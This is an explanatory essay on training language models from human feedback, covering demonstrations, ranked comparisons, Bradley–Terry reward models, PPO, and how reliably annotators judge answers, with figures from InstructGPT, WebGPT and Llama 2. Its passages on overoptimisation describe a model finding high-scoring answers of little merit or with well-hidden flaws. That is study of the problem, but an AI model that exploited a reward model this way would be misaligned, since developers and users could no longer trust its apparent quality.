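# Human Judgement of Model Answers as Training Data: Its Limits, and What Many Outputs Can Add

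## Training on written answers and training on compared answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation can still be useless as an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, and it returned three more requests for stories.

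People can help train a model by writing the answers they would like it to give, or by choosing among several answers it has written. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines the two. Lambert traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; edition dated February 2026).

### From a request to a ranking

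InstructGPT, the set of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, is old by now, but its training recipe is complete and well documented. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old.

The request goes first to an annotator, a person who writes or judges answers for training data. OpenAI had about 40 of them, contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The annotator writes the answer that a good model ought to give, perhaps three sentences about a rocket, two people in white suits and the trip home. This is a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce it, by raising the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstration after the request and the tokens before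 it. The quantity that training makes small, the loss, is

loss = −Σ log p(token | request, earlier tokens)

OpenAI's training set contained about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Annotators wrote most of the prompts, since few users sent plain instructions to GPT-3. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the annotators' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that the loss used for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of the wrong synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations as well as good ones. In use, the model also continues from its own words rather than an annotator's, so it can drift into text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Nor does the loss always track human judgement. After one pass through the demonstrations,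 InstructGPT began to predict unseen ones less well, yet further passes still raised its ratings from human judges.

The fine-tuned model now writes several complete answers, called candidates, to the Moon request. An annotator sees between four and nine of them, marks each from 1 to 7, and then ranks them, with ties allowed. Suppose there are four. A is short, friendly and correct. B is correct but uses terms like "lunar module" and "orbital insertion". C is friendly but puts the landing in 1959, and D digresses into the phases of the Moon. The annotator ranks them A, B, C, D.

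A ranking of K candidates gives K(K−1)/2 comparisons, each recording which of two candidates the judge preferred. Four candidates give six comparisons and nine give 36, and the judge has to read the prompt only once. Preference data consists of the prompts, candidates and comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, more than twice the number for which it had demonstrations.

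### From a ranking to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a judgement of every answer the model tries, which is far more than people can give, so a reward model replaces the annotator. For its reward model, OpenAI replaced the last layer of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with one that outputs a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer.

The link between scores and choices comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, each candidate has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, so that scores can take any value, and divide top and bottom by the strength of A. The result is

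P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the reward model scores the short friendly answer at 2.3 and the technical one at 1.3. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators would choose the friendly answer about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players is used to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

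Training looks for the scores that make the choices on record most probable. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the friendly answer, as expected, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the technical one. The slope of the loss has a size of 0.27 for the expected choice, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the unexpected choice, which narrows it. If 73 annotators in 100 make the expected choice, the two effects cancel and the gap settles at 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, but not necessarily how much better that answer is, since a slight advantage that everybody notices produces a large gap.

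The formula also implies that mistakes die out as the gap between scores grows, but people can still make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time, so the predicted agreement with the scores never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. Ouyang and colleagues found that the 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine answers were highly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised the data at the expense of new cases) within a single pass. They therefore kept the comparisons from each prompt together and averaged the loss over them. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one annotator each.

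### Training against the score

The language model now writes a new answer to the Moon request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 customer prompts, for which nobody had written or ranked answers.

There is an obvious danger here. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a model that trains hard enough against it may find answers with high scores and little merit, which is overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had come out of supervised fine-tuning:

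R = r(answer) − β log(p_now(answer) / p_SFT(answer))

p_now is the model's current probability of giving the answer, and p_SFT is its probability before reinforcement learning began. They set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 22,000 times (e^10) as probable loses 0.2 points of reward. They also mixed pretraining text into the training, because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

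Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The model trained on demonstrations alone ranked above GPT-3 and below the models also trained on comparisons. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, and attributes the gain to unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, the comparisons improved the answers mostly by selecting among things the model could already write.

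### Better than the alternatives shown

An answer marked "chosen" in a data set was only judged better than the answers it was compared with. If the annotator had seen only candidates C and D for the Moon request, C would have won despite its false date. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that even when every candidate for a prompt is wrong, a model can still learn from the choice if the annotator made it well, because a less wrong answer is an improvement.

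The InstructGPT paper gives an example in which two models were asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced mystical talk about the flavour of smelly feet, and InstructGPT produced a measured survey of what "some experts" believe. A person could sensibly rank these two answers, even though neither mentions that the question is absurd.

Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the score above which answers are good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. This provides a reference point, but it is only as good as the demonstrations and the reward model that scored them.

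### Which answers people should compare

Learning from comparisons began outside language. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Their judges watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one in each pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

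*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, using annotators' choices of the best of four continuations. For style, 5,000 choices were enough. For summaries, the team used 60,000, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues followed with larger models, closer supervision of the annotators and about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With length controlled for, annotators preferred their best model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The human summaries came from the Reddit posters themselves rather than professional summarisers, so surpassing them is a modest achievement. But the model had first been trained to imitate those same summaries, and training on comparisons then improved it beyond them.

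Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether it matters which answers people compare. In one version, annotators judged only the original model's answers. In the other, they kept judging new answers as training changed the model. On Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time, while on the simpler style tasks there was no real difference. Fresh comparisons probably help because training moves the model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If all the early Moon answers were two sentences long, the comparisons contain no evidence about a two-page answer with headings.

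Comparisons of the current model's own answers are on-policy data. Lambert uses the term a little more loosely, for answers from the same family of models, and describes such data as particularly important for RLHF, but admits that the need for them is not well documented. InstructGPT's comparisons were partly on-policy. Most were of answers from the models trained on demonstrations, and some were of answers from models that had already gone through PPO. Unlike comparisons, demonstrations do not go out of date when the model changes, because a good account of the Moon landing is as usable for the next model as for this one. Some comparisons are made by a model instead of a person, which is called AI feedback. How much developers now rely on it is not public, and Lambert calls the balance in the latest models unknown.

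### The argument for many answers

Demonstrations tie a model to what an annotator can write. Comparisons seem to offer a way past that limit, and the case for them, taken as far as it will go, runs like this:

1. People judge answers better than they write them.
2. Their choices track the quality of the answers.
3. A larger set of candidates contains a better best answer.
4. There is a reliable way to find that answer, or to build a still better one out of several candidates.

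If all four hold, many model answers and people to judge them can yield better training data than one person who writes alone.

Lambert treats the advantage of judging over writing as one of the core intuitions behind preference data. But he claims only that judging is easier, and people can find a judgement easy and still get it wrong. The claim about larger sets is almost true by definition, because adding a candidate cannot make the best one worse. More candidates may still add little, since a model that has learned that the landing took place in 1959 may give that date in all twenty. A larger set also helps only if someone can identify the best answer in it.

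The success of InstructGPT also doesn't settle whether choices track quality, because it was measured mainly by annotators' preferences, the same kind of judgement used to train the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that people who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely fitted one team's tastes. But the two groups could still have shared blind spots. Ziegler and colleagues had good reason to warn of this problem in their own work. Their annotators preferred the copying models' summaries even to human-written ones, perhaps because some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues later reported that the researchers themselves had thought the models' summaries fairly poor.

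## Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

The claim that people judge answers better than they write them can mean three things. The first is that comparing answers takes less time or skill than writing one, and so costs less. The second is that people differ less when they compare the same answers than when they each write their own. The third is that people can recognise answers better than any they could write. The first is enough for a developer who only wants cheaper data, but the argument for using many candidate answers depends on the third.

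### Llama 2's case against written answers

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models, makes all three claims. Meta began fine-tuning with public collections of instructions and answers, but found many of these too uniform and too poor for dialogue. Results improved notably when Meta set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand better ones, written by annotators working through outside vendors. The resulting model still differed markedly depending on the vendor. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

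To check the quality of the annotators' handwritten answers, the team manually compared them with samples from the fine-tuned model on 180 examples. To their surprise, the samples were often competitive with the handwritten ones. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers, and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 50 for every handwritten answer.

The check is a good reason to stop buying demonstrations, because a model that already writes about as well as the annotators has little left to learn from more of them. It is weak evidence for anything further, because "often competitive" doesn't give a count, and matching the annotators' writing doesn't show how well they judge.

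Many on Touvron's team at first preferred demonstrations to comparisons, because every token of a demonstration teaches the model something, while a comparison records only one choice. They came to think that imitation is limited by the people being imitated. Even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst work as well as their best. Its writing is also limited by the skill of the best annotators. People "arguably" vary less when they judge answers than when they write them, so a reward model soon learns to give bad answers low scores, and training removes them. A model may also write in ways that even the best annotator would not have thought of. Touvron and colleagues believe that annotators can still judge such answers, much as people who cannot paint can criticise paintings.

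Their evidence is a chart of successive versions of the model, in which the worst answers gradually disappear. That fits their account of the lower end. The chart doesn't compare the variability of judges with that of writers or test the ceiling.

### What a judgement costs

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest figures on how long judging and writing take. The researchers taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting passages as references, and their annotators wrote demonstrations with the same search tools. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, so judging saved a third of the time, a useful but modest saving. The team collected about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. At those averages, the demonstrations took about 1,550 hours and the comparisons about 3,600.

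A comparison also yields much less information than a written answer. WebGPT's annotators could rate the sources, mark the support for each claim and say how much better one answer was, but training used only whether an answer was better, worse or equal. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. The effort needed for one judgement is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to improve a model. Where answers are short, judging may not even save time. Reading and ranking several answers to an InstructGPT prompt was probably no quicker than writing one of its very short demonstrations.

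Nakano and colleagues kept comparisons down to ten minutes partly by asking annotators only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They thought that researching whether each claim was true would be too difficult and subjective. A judge who has to establish the truth may need to repeat the writer's research, which would use up most of the time saved by judging an answer instead of writing one. Judging was quick here because the model had to supply references with its answer.

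### Whether judges vary less than writers

WebGPT's annotators agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, counting it as half an agreement when one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. Random choices would give 50%, so judges vary a good deal. It is hard to say whether writers vary more, because two writers almost never produce the same text, so there is no comparable agreement rate.

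A fair test would have the same annotators write answers to one set of prompts and choose among candidate answers for another. Independent experts would then grade both the written and the chosen answers. If grades varied less between annotators for the chosen answers than for the written ones, annotators would be more uniform as judges than as writers. Touvron and colleagues offer no such measurement, so they are right to qualify their claim with "arguably".

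Llama 2 reports figures that support a narrower version of its argument. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. When they rated it "significantly better", the reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice 81% of the time. When they rated it negligibly better or were unsure, the model did so 55% of the time, little better than chance. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. A very bad answer usually loses by a wide margin, so judges who disagree about close pairs can still reject it. This makes Llama 2's argument about the worst writing plausible, but it gives less support to the argument about the best writing, where the candidates are close and judges are least reliable.

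### Answers that beat the human ones

WebGPT tests more directly whether people can judge answers better than they write them. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrations. They then drew 64 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons (best-of-N selection, with N = 64). Annotators preferred the selected answer to a demonstrator's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half.

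Selection seems to explain why the model's answers beat the demonstrators'. The best-of-64 answers beat single answers from the same imitating model 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a gap of 0.75, while the 56% win rate against the demonstrators is a gap of 0.24. Without selection, the imitating model would therefore be 0.51 below the demonstrators and would have won about 37% of comparisons against them. This is only an estimate, since it assumes that a single scale fits both sets of judgements.

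The same system beat the highest-voted answers on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider this larger margin less meaningful. Many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers, and people go there for original, simplified explanations, which the judges were not told to reward. On the other hand, these judges were new contractors who had minimal instructions and saw the answers without references, so they had not absorbed the criteria used in training.

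Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of selection. Annotators preferred summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained by imitation. They gave the top mark of 7 out of 7 to 45% of summaries from the team's best model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, 20% of those from a model of the same size trained by imitation, and 23% of the posters' own.

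These results show that human choices can train a model to write better answers than people typically write on the same task, but not quite that people can recognise better answers than any they could write. WebGPT's demonstrators spent about a quarter of an hour on each question, and the model beat their average work only narrowly, at 56%. The most skilled annotator, given more time, might have done better. The comparison was also uneven, because the model had 64 attempts and could visit many more websites, while the demonstrator submitted one answer. A person who wrote several drafts and kept the best would improve too.

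As with InstructGPT, the test relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, which scores the truth of answers to questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but worse than humans.

### When imitation beats the people it imitates

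Nakano and colleagues did not expect a model trained only by imitation to win more than half of comparisons with its demonstrators, though they noted that it might if it were less noisy than the demonstrators. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens, and its answer undermines the ceiling in Llama 2's argument.

Suppose k people write answers, each equally often for every kind of prompt. A model that imitates them perfectly gives each answer the average of their probabilities:

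p_model(answer | prompt) = (1/k) Σ p_i(answer | prompt)

If the model draws its answers from this mixture, their expected quality is the average of the writers' quality, which cannot exceed that of the best writer. Perfect imitation is worse than Touvron and colleagues suggest, because it only matches the average annotator.

But developers can change the mixture they sample from by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely answers. A temperature of τ usually means that each probability is raised to the power 1/τ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose each annotator gives 1969 as the year of the Moon landing 60% of the time and each of four wrong years 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that matches them is right 60% of the time. At 0.5, the figures before rescaling are 0.36 for the right year and 0.01 for each wrong one,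 so the model is right 0.36 / 0.40 = 90% of the time. Near zero, it almost always gives 1969, much as a majority vote among the annotators would, though no single annotator was that reliable.

The right answer doesn't need a majority to be the most common one. Suppose three specialists each always answer correctly in their own field and guess among ten possible answers elsewhere. On a question in one specialist's field, the right answer gets a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40%, while each wrong answer gets less than 7% because the guesses are spread across all ten.

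Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. From about a billion human games on the website Lichess, they made three sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a model on each set, using only the moves, without the board or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions, probably those where weak players are likely to blunder, but in different ways.

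The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, so a vote has fewer individual errors to remove, and they found less variety in that data. If annotators are similar, a small team of excellent writers with the same training and habits will produce better demonstrations, but the model will have less room to improve on them.

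A low temperature removes annotators' mistakes only if they make different ones. If 60% of the annotators believed that the landing took place in 1959, the model would give that date every time at a low temperature. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the case of independent errors, using simulated experts on a fictional world. They trained GPT-2 on the writing of 100 experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right, and the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. But they note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

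A model can still outdo its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is the expected quality of each expert's answer to a prompt, g is the probability that the answer on record comes from that expert, and E is the average over test prompts. In plain terms, the better expert on a subject must also supply more of the writing about it. That is often true of the public web, where lawyers write more about law than other people do. It need not be true of annotation. If a platform hands out prompts at random, g_a equals g_b on every prompt and the whole expression is zero. Sending prompts to annotators who know the subject would restore the condition.

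Abreu and colleagues also describe a case in which no single annotator knows the answer. One annotator might know who designed a spacecraft and another might know where that engineer was born. Neither could name the birthplace of the spacecraft's designer, but a model that had learned to combine the two facts could. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about their own result. They say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

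So a model trained to imitate demonstrations can outperform the people who wrote them, but it doesn't always. Stiennon and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of zero, and the large imitating model won only 43% of comparisons with the Reddit posters. On news articles, an imitating model at low temperature beat the human reference summaries, but the standard was low, since annotators also preferred the first three sentences of the article to those references. On Reddit, training on comparisons added something that averaging the writers had not. But comparisons have the same weakness as demonstrations, because a misconception common to all the judges enters the reward model just as easily.

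### Finding a solution and checking one

Much of the confidence in human judgement rests on an intuition from computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick way to solve them. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday parallels. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Jan Leike states the general principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that evaluation is easier than generation.

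NP is a poor basis for a general principle, though, because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

A defender of the principle can reply that a judge doesn't have to deal with every possible program. The judge can reject an obscure one and ask for another that clearly stops. This reply works well for a manager who delegates work and may refuse it. It works less well for an annotator who has to choose between two obscure programs, as Meta's annotators had to choose between two answers. It also assumes that a bad answer will look obscure, but training against a reward model favours any answer that scores well, including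 one with a well-hidden flaw.

How hard an answer is to judge probably depends more on what the judge has to establish than on the subject. A judge can confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out by looking in one place, but has to look everywhere to confirm that there is no flaw. It takes a minute to see that the pages of Wei's website load, and a very long time to establish that the site has no security holes. Leike says people are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but can much more easily tell whether a bug that a model points out is real. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, annotators found about 50% more flaws when a model suggested some, so unaided judges were missing many.

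Comparison makes judging easier in one respect, because a judge who finds a serious flaw in one answer can choose the other without having to confirm that it is good. When the judge sees no flaw in either, they have only general impressions to go on.

Saunders and colleagues also measured the difference between judging and writing inside models. They trained the same model to write answers and to predict whether an answer contained flaws. They then drew two answers, kept the one that the model rated less likely to be flawed, and compared its quality with that of an ordinary sample. The improvement is the generator-discriminator gap. If the ordinary sample is one of the same two answers, picked at random, a judge who finds the better answer with probability a will score

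win rate = 0.25 + 0.5a

because half the time the two are the same answer, which counts as a tie. A judge who guesses scores 50% and a perfect judge 75%.

The gap was positive on summaries and on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, except where a model could not do the task at all. But a positive gap is easy to reach, since a judge who finds the better answer only 60% of the time already scores 55%. The result shows that a model's judgement can improve on its own writing, but not that judging is the easier skill. Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation that evaluation is not always easier than generation. Their example is a plan to solve climate change, which raises economic questions that may depend on predictions about the climate.

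The result also doesn't simply carry over to people. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Experiments with language and images robustly supported the hypothesis, although the results varied by task. A positive gap is still possible, because choosing the better of two answers takes some discernment, but not necessarily as much as the model's writing suggests it has. People can usually follow a good explanation even if they couldn't write one. If the hypothesis is right, a model that writes fluently won't necessarily judge well, which matters for AI feedback.

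### A poem, a proof and a medical answer

Touvron and colleagues reproduce a demonstration that an annotator wrote for Llama 2, a poem to help readers remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. Most of the poem reads well, but the line for the eighth element is "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make". Almost any reader will notice that this line is awkward, but few could quickly write a better one that rhymes with "breath we take".

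Judging a poem like this clearly takes less work than writing one. A reader can count the lines, check the elements against a periodic table and hear the rhymes in about a minute. People can also recognise a better poem than they could write, because nearly everything that makes it good or bad is on the page. It's less clear that judges vary less than writers. They will agree about a missing element, but one may like a joke about balloons that another finds childish. Taste would decide more of the choices in serious poetry, where there is no list of elements to check.

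Now suppose that the prompt asks for every number whose square is three times the number itself. One candidate offers a proof that 3 is the only one:

1. Let x² = 3x.
2. Divide both sides by x.
3. Then x = 3.

The proof is short and confidently worded, but it is wrong. Its second step is valid only if x is not 0, and 0 also solves x² = 3x. A second, longer candidate rewrites the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 and gives both solutions, 0 and 3.

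A judge who would have written the second proof will probably catch the mistake in the first, but one who would have divided by x will miss it and may even mark the longer proof down for an unnecessary solution. Judging these proofs takes much the same knowledge as writing one, and a quick judgement is unreliable. If somebody points out that 0 works, either judge can confirm it in seconds. The premise therefore fails when the judge must find a hidden error alone, but holds once someone has pointed the error out. It also holds for a proof in a formal language, because a program can check every step, however hard the proof was to find.

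Who the judge is matters most for medical answers. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is warm and well organised, and says that a low dose with food is fine. The other curtly warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and tells the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist about a different painkiller. The second answer is better, but a layperson can't tell this from the wording. They can judge the tone and clarity of both answers, and might well choose the first.

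A doctor would choose correctly and could read both answers faster than she could write either. She might also recognise a better answer than she would have written, such as one that mentions another interaction she had forgotten. The layperson can neither write the answer nor judge it, and having twenty candidates instead of two would only add more answers that sound right.

References narrow the difference between the two judges, as they did in WebGPT. If the curt answer quotes the warning from the drug's leaflet, the layperson can see that the source supports it. But the warm answer may quote a page about ibuprofen that is accurate for most people and never mentions warfarin. Both answers then have a supporting source, and choosing between them takes knowledge that the layperson lacks. Nakano and colleagues found that checking facts without references often requires expertise, even with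 a search engine. A question like this one still requires some of that expertise when references are provided.

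## How annotators compare answers, and how often they agree

The argument for many answers also depends on people's choices tracking quality. Researchers can seldom measure quality directly, so they measure how often judges agree, assuming that people who respond to the same merits will make the same choices. The agreement rate varies with who the judges are, which answers they see, and exactly what they are asked to do.

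### One comparison, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves. They hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the cases where people disagreed, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. They wanted annotators to choose the summary that would best convey a post to someone who couldn't read it. The instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching its style. They give no rule for weighing one quality against another. An annotator choosing between a clear summary with a small mistake and an accurate but muddled one must rely on a feel for the task, which the researchers expected to come with practice.

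New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

For each real comparison, the annotator first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This brings out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. For example, if a summary reads "My sister told her friend that she has to move out", an annotator who hasn't read the post can see that either woman might be moving out. The annotator then read the post, compared the summaries and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other.

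Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to calculate agreement and showed annotators the cases on which they differed. The researchers occasionally judged the same pairs themselves, which let them work out how confident each annotator had to be before the annotator's choices matched their own 80% of the time. Annotators could discuss hard cases in a chat room or sometimes on a video call. They earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

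Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one by their own idea of helpfulness. The researchers selected workers for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, without checking their choices. The researchers hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking. But when they reviewed the workers, about 20 of them had supplied roughly 80% of the data.

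### Pairs, rankings and ratings

A choice between two answers is the simplest format, and it yields at most one bit of information. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four instead, so that annotators could spread the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates. To learn from such choices, they extended the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(b is chosen) = e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

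where r is the score of each candidate. Choosing one of four yields at most two bits. It shows that the winner beat three others, but leaves those three in no order.

A full ranking also orders the answers below the best one. Ouyang and colleagues got 36 pairs from each ranking of nine answers, but these were not 36 independent judgements, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the final order determine the other 28. Thirty-six separate choices have 2^36, or about 69 billion, possible outcomes, but nine answers can be ranked without ties in only 9! = 362,880 ways. A ranking of nine therefore holds at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half of the 36 bits that 36 separate choices could hold.

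One mistake in a ranking can also make several pairs wrong. If an annotator misreads the best answer and ranks it last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong. A reward model that treats those pairs as independent evidence will give the mistake far too much weight.

Ranking still saves a lot of work. In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators took about three minutes to compare two answers. At that pace, comparing nine answers as 36 separate pairs would take 108 minutes, and the annotator would have to read each answer eight times.

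Annotators can also rate one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5. Ratings can show that both candidates are bad, which a comparison cannot. Lambert describes how developers turn ratings into preference data by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. But annotators have to apply the same scale from one answer to the next, which is hard. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, so the team used comparisons.

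A graded preference records which of two answers an annotator prefers and how strongly. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Bai and colleagues used an even number of points, which rules out a tie. They discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so training used only which answer had won. Stiennon and colleagues tried similar filtering and found that it usually made the reward model less accurate, even though low-confidence choices were less useful than confident ones. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help either.

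Allowing ties matters most when the answers are similar. Annotators who have to pick a winner between two equally good answers choose almost at random. When annotators may call a tie, how often they do so varies greatly between studies. Lyu and colleagues recorded ties in 4.9% of judgements, while Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, recorded them in 30.9% of comparisons. This is probably partly because Bansal and colleagues drew all their answers from one small model, Alpaca-7B, while Lyu and colleagues paired answers from different models.

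Comparing answers is not always easier than judging them one at a time. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, wanted to know whether a model's reply was a reasonable next turn in a conversation. In pilot tests, annotators could not consistently rank reasonable replies against each other, apparently because they saw a reply as either reasonable or not. The researchers concluded that forced comparisons would add noise and lower agreement, so they asked annotators to say yes or no to whether each reply was reasonable.

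### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compare the same answers in pairs. If one answer in a pair had a higher rating, the ratings implied a preference for it. This implied preference differed from the direct comparison in 59.4% of 500 pairs.

That sounds worse than it is, because in most of these cases one format gave a tie and the other a winner:

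| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Counting ties, the two formats matched on 40.6% of pairs, not much better than the roughly 33% expected if they had been unrelated but had the same proportions of ties and wins.

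The results would have differed a good deal even within a single format, since one annotator's comparisons matched the majority choice of three others only 62.7% of the time. But the format also seems to change what annotators pay attention to. For one pair, the annotators who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but in the ratings the dense answer lost marks for its density and for not following the instructions. A lively answer benefits from the contrast when it appears beside a dull one, while annotators probably check an answer more closely against the request when they see it alone.

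The format also affected how much a model appeared to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. The clear advantage of training on comparisons had disappeared, though the difference is too small to show that training on ratings is better. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore see a larger gain than ratings would show.

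### How often judges agree

An agreement rate means little without the rate that guessing would give. Two people who choose at random agree half the time on pairs and a quarter of the time when there are four candidates. A common correction is Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

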